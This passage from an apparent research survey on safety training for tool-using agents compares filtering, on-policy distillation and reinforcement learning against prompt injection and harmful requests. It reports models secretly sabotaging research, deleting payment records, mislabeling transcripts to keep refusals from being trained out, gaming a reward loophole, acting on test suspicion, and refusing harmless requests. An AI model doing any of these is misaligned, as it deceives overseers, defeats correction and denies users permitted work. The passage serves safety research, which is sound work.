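Deleting the harmful actions from a trajectory may not remove everything harmful in it. For *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write tool-use trajectories in which an agent took harmful actions, such as shutting down another agent's process or using resources without permission. Gemini then made a filtered set by deleting those actions. Dixit fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 trajectories of each kind, then tested each copy 1,000 times in a scenario from *Agentic Misalignment* where it could leak confidential information.

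| Training data | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmful steps deleted | 24.6% |
| Harmful steps kept | 24.9% |

Filtering made almost no difference. Dixit attributes this to *phantom transfer*, in which a tendency from how the data was generated spreads through the whole trajectory and passes to the student. This seems to explain only part of the increase, because leaks rose by 20.0 points after training on the filtered data and by 10.9 points after training on Gemini's harmless data. The filtered data's harmful origin therefore accounts for at most 9.1 points.

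Deleting steps may also have contributed. In a published example, the filter reduces eight tool calls to five, and such cuts could leave patterns that trajectories written as harmless don't have. Dixit suggests a test in which the tools and their arguments are renamed at random. If the effect disappeared, it would come from the wording. If it remained, it might come from the order of the calls.

Rewritten demonstrations could help more than this filtered data. When an editor replaces the forwarding call, the demonstration shows the agent encountering the planted instruction and declining it, whereas Dixit's filter removes the whole incident. The filtered trajectories also contain no reasoning about why an action is wrong. But rewording the data may not be enough. Dixit cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher's traits survived a paraphrase of the entire dataset.

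The experiment used one base model and one prompt for the leaking scenario, and the trained models showed no scheming on another set of tests. The results support the idea that clean-looking data can make an agent less safe. But the experiment measured how often agents leaked, not when, so it gives no reason to expect the harm to appear late in an episode.

### When a model suspects a test

The best evidence that a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects safety comes from changing that suspicion directly. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. Some of its perfect score therefore seems to have depended on recognizing the test, though most did not unless the suppression was incomplete.

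What a model writes about being tested is weaker evidence. In the scenario where research agents had objected to an experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 of the 20, it wrote that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These rates are too close, and the numbers too small, to show that suspicion made a difference. AISI found that, when asked, all four Claude models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use, but a model that can tell the difference may not act on it.

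Suspicion could explain a failure on turn 11 only if the agent behaved well while it suspected a test and then became convinced that the situation was real. A developer could check for this by measuring suspicion at every turn. These studies compare whole runs with and without suspicion, which can't show when it changed during a run.

### Failures in models already trained for safety

The case studies by Lynch and colleagues include early failures. In one, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a founder who is closing a company and has paid himself $35,000 from its accounts. The agent sends 11 investors a figure that the company's lawyer hasn't approved, drafts a reply to one of them that omits the payment, and deletes the payment from a spreadsheet. It refuses when the founder asks it to rewrite board minutes to imply approval.

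The agent complied first and refused later, rather than the reverse, most likely because faking board approval is more obviously wrong than tidying a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 could recognize the problem sooner, since it refused to send the notice in another run. Earlier compliance might still have made later compliance more likely. A developer could test this by putting the spreadsheet request after a history in which the agent had already refused to send the notice.

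In this scenario, DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. In the research scenario, 10 of the 12 models never secretly sabotaged the work in a combined 200 runs.

Changing circumstances can also cause an agent to fail late in an episode. Claude Opus 4.5, working as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, raised a legitimate concern about a safety claim and accepted the leadership's decision to go ahead. Then the company released the model, a colleague resigned and the evidence disappeared from a shared drive. Opus tried to email outside auditors, but the message was blocked. It then helped a hesitant employee draft a routine-looking question about testing methods, which the employee posted in a private chat channel shared with other labs. A test that ended with the leadership's decision would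 have recorded good behavior. It is unclear from the transcript whether the length of the episode mattered or only the new events.

Some failures don't require a long episode. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that transcripts with this label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When the prompt said this about the *other* label, the model gave the wrong label in 3.3% of calls. Only the stated consequence changed, so the cause is clearer here than in any of the long case studies.

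### Fixed prefixes and full episodes in the same agent

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* comes closest to comparing safety on given prefixes with safety in full episodes. The researchers trained four versions of the add-on for Qwen3.5-9B, each on target actions written by a different model. They tested each version on fixed prefixes from held-out tasks, cut just after the user's last request, and let it run through 30 harmful tasks.

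| Source of the target actions | Stopped safely after a fixed prefix | Attacks that succeeded in full episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B itself | 95.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 79.5% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.0% | 13.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.7% | 36.7% |

The versions rank in the same order on both tests, so the fixed prefixes were a useful guide here. The agents look safer in the full episodes. The version trained on Qwen3.5-27B's targets failed to stop after about a fifth of the prefixes, but only one attack in 30 succeeded in the full episodes. An agent that misses its chance to stop may still stop a step later or fail to carry out the attack. The two tests also used different tasks, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

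The researchers inserted up to eight harmless requests before the final harmful one, and attacks succeeded in 6.7% to 10.0% of cases, with no upward trend as requests were added. This is evidence that length alone does not make safe behavior disappear, but the harmless requests gave the agent no mistakes of its own to build on. The training prefixes also came from the agent's own runs, which is the most favorable case for this kind of training.

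Results for chat models are less reassuring. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models with users who say they plan to treat their own illness. The models gave unsafe advice in 26.4% of first replies and 63.0% of second replies. Models that did better on the first reply usually did better over the whole conversation, but the order reversed for 4 of the 28 pairs of models. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) found that conversations ended about equally harmful whether or not the model had firmly refused at the start.

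A fixed set of test conversations can also become outdated. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), one such set found almost no failures in Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models, while methods that adapted to the model's replies succeeded in 45%, 19% and 77% of attempts on three tasks. Those methods search for failures, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use. But they show that a model can pass every stored prefix and still fail in a live conversation.

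No published study seems to have trained an agent on rewritten demonstrations and compared its safety on the demonstrations' prefixes, on its own prefixes and in full episodes. Such a study would need a closed sandbox, because agents under test can do real damage. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine cybersecurity evaluation in which agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI runs such evaluations with open internet access and some safety filters turned off.

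## Distilling a safe teacher on the student's own outputs

On-policy distillation moves the student's probabilities toward a safer teacher's on text the student writes itself, so it needs no edited trajectories. The student gets feedback on the prefixes it actually produces, including those that contain its own mistakes. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the method for language models to two 2024 papers, by Agarwal and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2025 Thinking Machines Lab report with showing that feedback on every token trains a model more efficiently than RL with one score per answer.

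### One forwarding call, token by token

With $\pi_\theta$ for the student and $\pi_e$ for the teacher, the usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \Big[ \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_e(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \Big].$$

This is reverse KL. A version that needs less compute estimates each term from only the token the student wrote, and uses the teacher's log-probability for that token minus the student's as feedback. Suppose the mailbox agent has just read the planted instruction and writes three tokens.

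| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.6 | 0.001 | −6.40 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| invoice | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.29 |

Nearly all the negative feedback falls on "Forward", because the teacher would almost never start that way. After "Forward", though, "the invoice" is a natural continuation. An RL penalty on the whole reply would have made all three tokens less likely.

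SFT would instead train on the teacher's text. If the teacher writes "Open message three" and the student gives those tokens probabilities of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is 1.20 + 0.11 + 0.22 = 1.53, and training raises all three probabilities. This teaches the student a good alternative, but no example shows what to do after "Forward". Distillation that scores only the tokens the student writes takes less compute, but it can reinforce "Open" only when the student happens to write it. Computing the KL over the whole vocabulary also uses the teacher's higher probability for "Open" when the student writes "Forward".

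### What each objective aims at

SFT on a teacher's text minimizes forward KL. Di and colleagues worked out that a student with several teachers would learn the arithmetic mean of their distributions under forward KL, and the geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one, under reverse KL. Their result also covers a single teacher when training keeps the student near its starting point, because the starting model then acts as a second teacher.

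If the starting model forwards the invoice with probability 0.6 and the safe teacher with probability 0.001, the arithmetic mean is 30%. The geometric mean is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.001}}{\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.001} + \sqrt{0.4 \times 0.999}} \approx 3.7\%.$$

Under reverse KL, a teacher that gives an action almost no probability can make the student very unlikely to take it. This is useful when the action is harmful, but a bad teacher can suppress a good action in the same way. If one teacher warns the user with probability 90% and another with probability 0.01%, the arithmetic mean is 45% and the normalized geometric mean is 2.9%.

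Di and colleagues also show that the reverse-KL target can favor a wrong opening in long replies, because it gives more weight to openings after which the teachers agree. Agreement at each token is the sum of $\sqrt{p_1 p_2}$ over the vocabulary, which is 1 for identical teachers. If the teachers agree perfectly after the forwarding call but only to 0.9 at each of the 50 tokens after the safe choice, the forwarding call's share of the target rises from 3.7% to about 88%. Training that scores each token only by its own feedback avoids this effect, but it no longer optimizes for the whole-reply target.

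In theory, a student can reach a low reverse KL without training on its own text. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) proves that trajectories written by the teacher can give an equally good guarantee, even if the student can't fully represent the teacher, but this requires a special algorithm rather than ordinary SFT. The noisy experts in Sriraman and colleagues' work are a different case because the student has to do better than the text it learns from.

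Liu, Wei and Zimmert also show that common on-policy losses can settle on the wrong policy. For example, a poor mailbox agent might constantly open attachments, while a good one handles attachments badly but almost never opens any. The good agent looks worse on the poor agent's rollouts because they are full of opened attachments, so training may never switch to it. Liu, Wei and Zimmert correct for this by giving less weight to prefixes that the policy being evaluated would rarely reach.

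### A teacher with hidden guidelines

A developer who has no safer model to use as a teacher can use *self-distillation*, in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the student with extra information in its context, such as safety guidelines that the student does not see. The teacher's distribution is $\pi_0(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})$, where $\pi_0$ is the frozen copy and $c$ is the guidelines. The teacher only scores what the unguided student writes, whereas in the hidden-prompt method described earlier, the guided model writes the training text itself.

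*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets of guidelines in the teacher's context. The set for harmful requests states that the request is harmful and that refusal is the only allowed action. The set for harmless requests requires the teacher to help directly and add no disclaimers. The developer must therefore know which training requests are harmful. The loss is an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL.

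The wording of the guidelines strongly affects how safe the student becomes. Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 30 versions of the guidelines for harmful requests and measured how often each turned the frozen model's unsafe reply into a safe one. For Qwen3-0.6B, a mild version did so for 11% of requests and a strict one for 77.5%. After training on a small dataset with the mild version, the student still gave harmful replies to 73% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, compared with 5% after training with the strict version. But the strict version raised refusals of harmless requests on one test from 0.3% to 23.5%.

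The guided teacher differed from the original model most on the first 10 tokens of the original model's own replies to harmful requests. The differences had faded by about the 30th token and were concentrated in words such as "Sure" and "Here". An agent may instead decide whether to comply many turns into an episode, at the start of the action that follows a planted instruction.

*SafeSteer* builds its teacher without guidelines. Li, An and colleagues find a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and add it at every token. This teacher refuses everything, including harmless requests, so they apply the loss only to 50 tokens typical of refusals. They train on 100 harmful requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, average attack success over seven tests fell from 4.6% to about 1.5% with no loss of general ability. For Llama-3-8B, it fell only from 3.8%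 to 3.5%. The main results don't include SFT. They also omit the rate of needless refusals, which is important because the teacher refuses everything.

Restricting the loss to 50 tokens also changes where its minimum lies. In the loss as written, a token with student probability $p$ and teacher probability $q$ contributes $p \log(p/q)$, which is lowest at $p = q/e$. The loss therefore pulls the student's probability for each refusal token toward about 37% of the teacher's instead of toward the teacher's full probability.

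### Harm, over-refusal and ability compared with SFT

Two more studies compare distillation with SFT. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, restrict self-distillation to tokens that matter for safety. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, give the teacher a written list of safety principles (a "constitution") and fine-tune the teacher before it scores the student's outputs. Their student models answer questions about images.

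Each cell gives the percentages before training, after SFT and after distillation. In the rows from Fu and colleagues and *EOPSA*, SFT means ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues' method of training a model on its own filtered refusals. Ability in those rows is the average score on reasoning and programming tests. In the rows from Wen and colleagues, it is accuracy on MathVista, a set of math problems with images.

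| Study and student | Harmful replies | Harmless requests refused | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 / 19.0 / 15.4 | 1.7 / 14.8 / 6.4 | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Fu and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 / 13.8 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 4.6 / 11.9 | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Fu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 27.3 / 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.8 / 8.1 / 6.2 | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| Fu and colleagues, DeepSeek 1.5B | 73.3 / 42.0 / 32.3 | 0.7 / 13.9 / 6.3 | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
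| Fu and colleagues, DeepSeek 8B | 54.8 / 10.0 / 8.8 | 0.3 / 8.0 / 4.1 | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |
| *EOPSA*, Qwen3-1.7B | 45.6 / 20.5 / 8.9 | 0.2 / 2.6 / 6.2 | 62.8 / 60.3 / 61.7 |
| *EOPSA*, Qwen3-4B | 28.6 / 7.0 / 1.9 | 1.2 / 2.8 / 6.2 | 74.7 / 74.1 / 74.3 |
| *EOPSA*, DeepSeek 7B | 54.8 / 29.6 / 3.9 | 1.4 / 4.2 / 14.6 | 66.7 / 64.8 / 66.7 |
| Wen and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B | 29.6 / 26.3 / 18.9 | 5.0 / 4.5 / 5.2 | 74.8 / 69.4 / 72.7 |
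| Wen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.4 / 18.2 / 16.4 | 2.7 / 4.5 / 5.4 | 65.6 / 62.3 / 66.0 |
| Wen and colleagues, InternVL-3.5-8B | 21.2 / 23.0 / 16.7 | 2.5 / 5.9 / 3.4 | 75.2 / 70.5 / 72.5 |

Distilled students gave fewer harmful replies than SFT students in 10 of the 11 rows and kept more ability in all of them, though sometimes by very little. However, they refused more harmless requests in 6 rows and fewer in 5.

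The advantage in ability is also less certain than it looks. When *EOPSA* tested Fu and colleagues' method, both Qwen students scored below SFT on ability, by about half a point or less. All three students also refused at least twice as many harmless requests as their SFT counterparts. Fu and colleagues also used HarmBench both to compare guidelines and as one of their tests, which probably inflates their safety results a little.

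The results of SFT also depend on the training data. After SFT on STAR-1, the dataset written by a larger teacher, 11.7% of Qwen3-1.7B's replies were harmful, close to the rate after distillation, but the model refused 22.8% of harmless requests.

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the much better result in the table needed a better teacher as well as text written by the student. When they ran plain on-policy distillation on Qwen3-VL-4B with the SFT model as the teacher, 25.7% of replies were harmful, barely below the 26.3% for SFT, and MathVista accuracy was 5.3 points lower.

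### The student's text or the teacher's probabilities

On-policy distillation differs from SFT in who writes the training text and in what the student learns from each token. SFT gives the student one correct token at each position, while distillation can give it the teacher's probabilities for every alternative. The comparisons in the table change both the writer and the training signal.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* comes closer to separating them. Its teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, learned safety during pretraining, and the student is an ordinary model of the same size. The researchers trained one copy of the student to match the teacher's probabilities on text the student wrote, and another on text the teacher wrote. After both copies were trained on the same safety post-training data, attacks succeeded 0.2% and 0.3% of the time. The difference appeared only after further fine-tuning on harmless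 math problems.

| Teacher | Who wrote the text | Attack success after further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None, safety post-training only | – | 14.2% |
| Safe from post-training | Student | 15.8% |
| Safe from pretraining | Teacher | 15.5% |
| Safe from pretraining | Student | 5.2% |

The benefit depended on both the special teacher and the use of the student's own text. This is the best evidence in these studies that on-policy text matters for safety, although the direction of the KL divergence changed along with the text. But when a fifth of the later fine-tuning data was harmful, the distilled student did no better than one with ordinary safety training.

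Other results suggest that the teacher's probabilities can preserve ability without on-policy text. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-4-12B on the same 5,000 tool-use trajectories with SFT, with DPO (a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies), and with self-distillation on stored text. They measured how far each version had moved from the original on 500 ordinary questions. The forward KL was 0.001 after self-distillation, 44 times lower than after SFT and 29 times lower than after DPO.

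*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is another example, because its published algorithm never samples from the student, despite the title. The algorithm repairs a model that an attacker has fine-tuned to be harmful as well as useful. The original safe model supplies the target probabilities on harmful requests, and the compromised model supplies them on the useful task. In one test with Llama-2-7B, harmful replies fell from 62.1% to 2.4%, and accuracy at writing database queries rose from 61.1% to 62.6%. A form of SFT that gives extra weight to some tokens reduced harmful replies to 6.3%, but accuracy dropped to 35.8%. The repair depended partly on the prompt format, since 19.7% of replies were harmful with a minimal one.

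### Unsafe openings and weak early rollouts

In the three-token example, the teacher barely discouraged "the invoice" after "Forward". *EOPSA* measured this problem in longer replies by cutting off the student's reply to a harmful request after $t$ tokens, letting the guided teacher finish it, and counting how often the result was safe. This *teacher rescue rate* fell steeply as the student's part got longer. Beyond some point, the teacher's probabilities can therefore train the student to continue an unsafe reply fluently.

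The problem is worst early in training, when the student still writes many unsafe openings. But short rollouts also have a drawback: in a test with the roles swapped, students continued the teacher's safe openings more safely when those openings were longer. *EOPSA* therefore starts with rollouts of 128 tokens and allows longer ones once the rescue rate at that length reaches 75%. In the paper's run, the limit jumped to 1,024 tokens at step 50. Without the token filter, Qwen3-1.7B resisted 86.1% of harmful requests with this schedule, compared with 84.2% at a fixed 128 tokens and 82.8% at a fixed 1,024.

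A schedule cannot help if the student's guided copy is unsafe from the first token, or if the student never does anything worth reinforcing, as with the weak ScienceWorld agent.

Practice on unsafe openings can also help. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of an unsafe reply and makes the model continue it. Against the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek student, this attack succeeded 8.2% of the time after SFT and 0.4% after Fu and colleagues' distillation. Prefilling success fell for all five of their students. Edited demonstrations rarely show a model recovering from an unsafe opening. However, PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting its request, worked better against the distilled version for three of the five students.

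### Style that drowns out safety

Guidelines change how a teacher writes as well as what it decides. *EOPSA* found that about 8% of tokens accounted for more than 80% of the total KL divergence. Of those high-divergence tokens, 71% involved differences judged irrelevant to safety, and that 71% accounted for about half of the group's divergence.

The filter keeps a token only if the student's and teacher's most likely words form a pair on a list of safety-related changes, such as "make" to "check". A language model compiles the list before training. With Qwen3-1.7B, the filter cut the tokens in the loss from about 650 per reply to 9 and raised the share of harmful requests that the student resisted from 83.5% to 89.2%. Adding the rollout schedule raised that share to 91.2%. The discarded tokens were also useful, since training only on function words such as "the" and "of" raised resistance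 from 54.4% to 75.6%.

Wen and colleagues report a more serious failure. With the constitution in its context, their teacher wrote short, cautious answers, and reverse KL made the student's answers even shorter and more cautious. In pairwise comparisons with the original model, where 50% is a tie, the trained Qwen3-VL-4B had a win rate of 64.5% on safety but only 25.0% on helpfulness. Adding forward KL where the teacher was uncertain raised helpfulness to 45.9% but lowered safety to 50.8%.

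They use rewritten demonstrations to train the teacher instead. Stronger models that are shown the constitution write safe answers, and the base model rewrites them in its own words. The teacher trains on these rewrites and on the base model's original answers to ordinary requests, then scores the student's own outputs. The student's win rates were 77.8% on safety and 81.3% on helpfulness. Leaving out the base model's own text lowered MathVista accuracy from 72.7% to 64.6%, and training the teacher for five epochs instead of two lowered the safety win rate to 55.7%.

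### What an editor cannot supply

Distillation needs token probabilities, which a human editor or a commercial model that returns only text cannot supply. Knowing only the teacher's probability for the student's chosen token may not be enough, because Liu, Wei and Zimmert prove that learning from this alone can take far more data than learning from the full distribution. Storing full distributions takes a lot of space, so Dhouib and colleagues keep the probabilities of the teacher's most likely tokens and combine the rest into one number.

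The teacher and student may also split text into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be compared token by token. *Can Native Safety Travel?* handles this by grouping tokens that cover the same stretch of text. After later fine-tuning, attacks on a 3-billion-parameter Llama student succeeded 11.6% of the time if distillation had used this grouping and 23.6% if it had matched tokens by position. The rate was 18.7% with ordinary safety post-training and no distillation, so matching by position was worse than not distilling.

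A developer could get around the editor's limitation by showing the edited run to the teacher but not the student, so that the teacher scores the agent's own text with a good example in its context. Wen and colleagues tried something similar with reference answers to image questions. Their student's win rate against the original model was only 44.7% on safety and 14.4% on helpfulness, worse than any other variant they tested on the same comparison. An edited agent run might work better because it shows a decision in context, but this result is a reason to test the idea on a small scale first.

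### Agents that call tools

Apart from the drift measurements in *RAISED*, the safety results so far come from tests of single replies in chat, reasoning, image or database-query tasks. Two studies include agents that use tools, and both train them to resist planted instructions.

*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) builds two versions of each training example, one with a planted instruction and one without. The student replies to the version with the instruction. The frozen original model acts as the teacher and scores that reply with the clean version in its context, so it has no planted instruction to obey. Token-level feedback helps because a reply may carry out both the user's task and the attacker's, and only the attacker's part should become less likely. *Erase the Injected Region* (2026) extends the idea to images and other media by removing the planted content from the teacher's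 copy.

The training data for *SecOPD* are ordinary instructions without tools. On a test similar to this data, the researchers trained a separate attacking model against each version of Qwen3.6-27B. Attacks succeeded on 97.9% of examples with the original model, 94.0% after DPO, 61.2% after GRPO and 9.0% after on-policy distillation. On AgentDojo, where the model had tools and the attacks took a fixed form, the success rate was 4.7% after distillation and 5.5% after DPO, a difference of about 8 attacks out of 949. Distillation's large advantage over DPO on single replies therefore did not show up in the agent test, though it might against an attacker that adapts to the agent.

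*RAISED* trains on tool use directly, but off-policy. A frozen copy of the model generates tasks, solves them with working tools and writes instructions to plant in the tool results. The student then reads the same trajectory, with or without the planted text, and learns to match the probabilities the frozen copy produces from the clean version. On AgentDojo, attack success against Gemma fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, and the share of tasks the agent completed under attack rose from 64.0% to 80.5%. Without attacks, its completion rate fell by 1 percentage point. A DPO-based defense was about as secure but lowered that rate by 7 points.

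Dhouib and colleagues also found that agents trained with earlier defenses could become too suspicious of tool results. In one example, a user asked an agent to change a password, which required a verification code that the agent's tools could retrieve. The original model fetched the code and finished the task, while the defended one stopped and asked the user for the code. The *RAISED* tasks therefore include many in which the agent should follow instructions in a tool result. A mailbox agent likewise has to tell legitimate requests from malicious ones so that it can send the accountant an invoice while ignoring an impostor.

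*RAISED* shows that stored trajectories can make an agent much safer when they come from the agent's own model and the targets are full probabilities. But the frozen copy took every action in those trajectories without an attack. As with edited runs, the student therefore gets no practice at continuing after it has obeyed a planted instruction, and the AgentDojo success rate doesn't measure what the student would do at that point.

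## Safety reinforcement learning, with and without a warm start

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a score for each episode, not the teacher's token probabilities that distillation requires. A checker in a sandbox can often compute this score. But RL can reinforce only what the agent already does some of the time, so several research groups first run SFT on safe demonstrations, called a *warm start*, and then run RL.

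Most of them use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares the agent's attempts at the same task with one another. If attempt $i$ out of $G$ earns the reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

If every attempt at a task gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from that task. Suppose the mailbox agent ignores a planted instruction and finishes the user's task once in 100 attempts, and all its other attempts score zero. A group of eight attempts then contains a success only $1 - 0.99^8 \approx 7.7\%$ of the time. If demonstrations raise the success rate to one in five, 83% of groups contain at least one success.

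RL can also train an agent to refuse everything if the reward depends only on avoiding harm, because the agent is much more likely to discover refusal by trial and error than to learn to notice the planted line and continue the task. Demonstrations can show the harder behavior, but the reward has to include usefulness too, or RL may push the agent back toward refusal.

### Repairing the agent's own failures

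Yin and colleagues call their method FATE. It builds the warm start from the agent's own failed runs, and each round has six steps:

1. The agent attempts a set of development tasks. Checkers score each run on security, usefulness, avoidance of needless refusal, and valid tool use.
2. For each failure, the same agent reads the task, the failed run and the checkers' feedback, and writes eight repaired runs.
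3. The checkers reset the environment, execute each repair and score it.
4. A filter removes repairs that fall below minimum scores for usefulness, refusal or tool use. It also removes any repair that another one matches on all four scores and beats on at least one.
5. The agent trains with SFT on 2,048 of the remaining repairs.
6. The agent writes new repairs in groups of eight and trains on them with a variant of GRPO, whose reward combines all four scores.

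In one example, a user asks the agent to copy a flight's arrival time from an email into a travel note. The email's footer tells the agent to forward the note to an outside address, and the agent prepares to do so without updating the note. In the chosen repair, the agent takes only the arrival time from the email, updates the note and sends nothing. A repair in which the agent simply refused would have failed the minimum for usefulness.

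However, the filter sets no minimum for security, so if none of the eight repairs is safe, one that completes both the user's task and the attacker's could still enter the training data.

After two rounds, attacks on Qwen3-8B in held-out AgentDojo tasks succeeded 54.0% of the time, down from 81.2%. The agent complied with 12.5% of harmful requests in AgentHarm, down from 71.9%. It refused slightly fewer legitimate tasks, so it did not become safer by refusing everything. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the success rate of AgentDojo attacks fell only from 88.4% to 71.8%, perhaps because a weak agent seldom writes a good repair.

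### How much the supervised stage contributed

Yin and colleagues also tested versions of FATE with parts removed or replaced.

| Version | AgentDojo attacks succeed | User's task completed under attack | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% |
| SFT on the failed runs themselves | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% |
| Repairs without filtering | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
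| Repairs by a stronger model | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| Filtered repairs, SFT only | 57.2% | 36.1% | 17.2% |
| SFT and RL, security score only | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| Full FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |

Most of the safety gain in this study came from SFT on the rewritten demonstrations. It accounts for 24.0 of the 27.2 points by which attack success fell, and for 54.7 of the 59.4 points by which compliance with harmful requests fell. The AgentHarm rates are mostly multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test had 64 tasks. If so, RL prevented only three more cases of compliance. No version used RL without SFT, so the ablations don't show what RL would have achieved starting from the untrained agent.

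The version that used only the security score as its reward resisted slightly more attacks than SFT alone but completed fewer of the user's tasks, as expected when the reward doesn't include task completion.

Training on repairs by a stronger model did slightly worse than full FATE and about as well as SFT on the agent's own repairs. Yin and colleagues don't name the stronger model or say whether RL followed, so this is weak evidence for using the agent's own text. Filtering seems to have mattered more than the source of the repairs, but the paper reports identical figures for unfiltered repairs and for a run with a quarter of the usual checks, so one of those entries may be a mistake.

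FATE keeps the repair prompt in the context during both SFT and RL, so the agent gets no reward for acting safely in an ordinary episode, where it has no failed run to read. The improvement on held-out tasks suggests that learning to repair carried over to acting. Deleting the repair prompt before training would match deployment better, but the repairs might then rely on information from the failed run that the agent can no longer see.

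### RL on agents that already refuse

A warm start may be unnecessary if the agent already behaves safely in some of its attempts. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a method that skips the warm start and trains directly with GRPO. At each turn the agent writes a plan and, if it chooses, an explicit safety check. It then calls a tool, gives its answer, or calls a refusal tool that ends the episode.

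The reward is based on whole episodes. The agent attempts each task four times, and a language model judge compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt's reward is mainly the number of comparisons it wins, with smaller adjustments for format and length. The judge can rank an immediate refusal above an attempt that obeys a planted instruction at first and refuses later. It can also rank four unsafe attempts against each other, so the agent may still learn from attempts that would all get the same pass-or-fail score.

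Each cell gives the rate before and after training. The last column covers attacks planted in tool results.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Planted attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% / 87% | 13% / 15% | 40% / 33% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% / 89% | 13% / 23% | 46% / 43% |
| Phi-4 | 94% / 88% | 43% / 19% | 28% / 39% |

All three models refused most harmful tasks before training, so RL had plenty of refusals to reinforce. Phi-4 had refused too much, and RL restored its usefulness but made it somewhat less safe. Resistance to planted instructions (prompt injection) rose by 7 and 3 points in two models and fell by 11 points in the third. These results support using RL without a warm start to teach models which requests to refuse, but not to teach them to handle prompt injection.

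The prompt may have served as a kind of warm start. With no training, GPT-4o refused none of the harmful tasks in its ordinary setup, but 92% when it had the safety check and refusal tool. Qwen2.5-7B refused 87% of harmful tasks when trained with the full method, 59% when trained without the explicit check, and 79% when a single score for each run replaced the paired comparisons. The check can't be essential for every model, though, because the trained Qwen3 model wrote one in only 0.1% of turns.

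*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) also describes a training loop with no supervised stage. The agent should carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones, and ask the user to confirm sensitive ones. It should also ask when a tool's output could trigger a sensitive operation. The agent gets no reward if it refuses or double-checks a harmless request, which discourages blanket caution.

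Sha and colleagues had to close a loophole in the reward for malicious requests. At first the agent lost reward only for properly marked tool calls, so it learned to attempt calls without the marker. They then trained a classifier to check that the reply was a refusal.

During training, the confirmation step uses a random "yes" or "no" in place of a user's answer. After a "yes", the agent earns its reward only by going ahead, even if a malicious tool suggested the operation. In the mailbox, asking for confirmation would therefore protect the invoice only if the user read the question carefully.

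### Clean demonstrations, attacked practice

FATE's demonstrations show the agent encountering an attack and declining it. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, give SFT and RL different jobs. They built 60 simulated environments for training, covering services such as hotel bookings and medical records. The agent first trains with SFT on successful runs without attacks, then practices with GRPO in environments that contain planted instructions. The reward is

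$$R = R_{\text{task}} - R_{\text{injected}},$$

where the terms measure how far the agent completed the user's task and the attacker's. Completing only the user's task earns 1. Doing nothing earns 0, so refusal is not the best strategy, but completing both tasks also earns 0.

Each cell gives the share of the user's task completed under attack, followed by the attack success rate. ToolHazard-Bench uses 28 environments not used in training.

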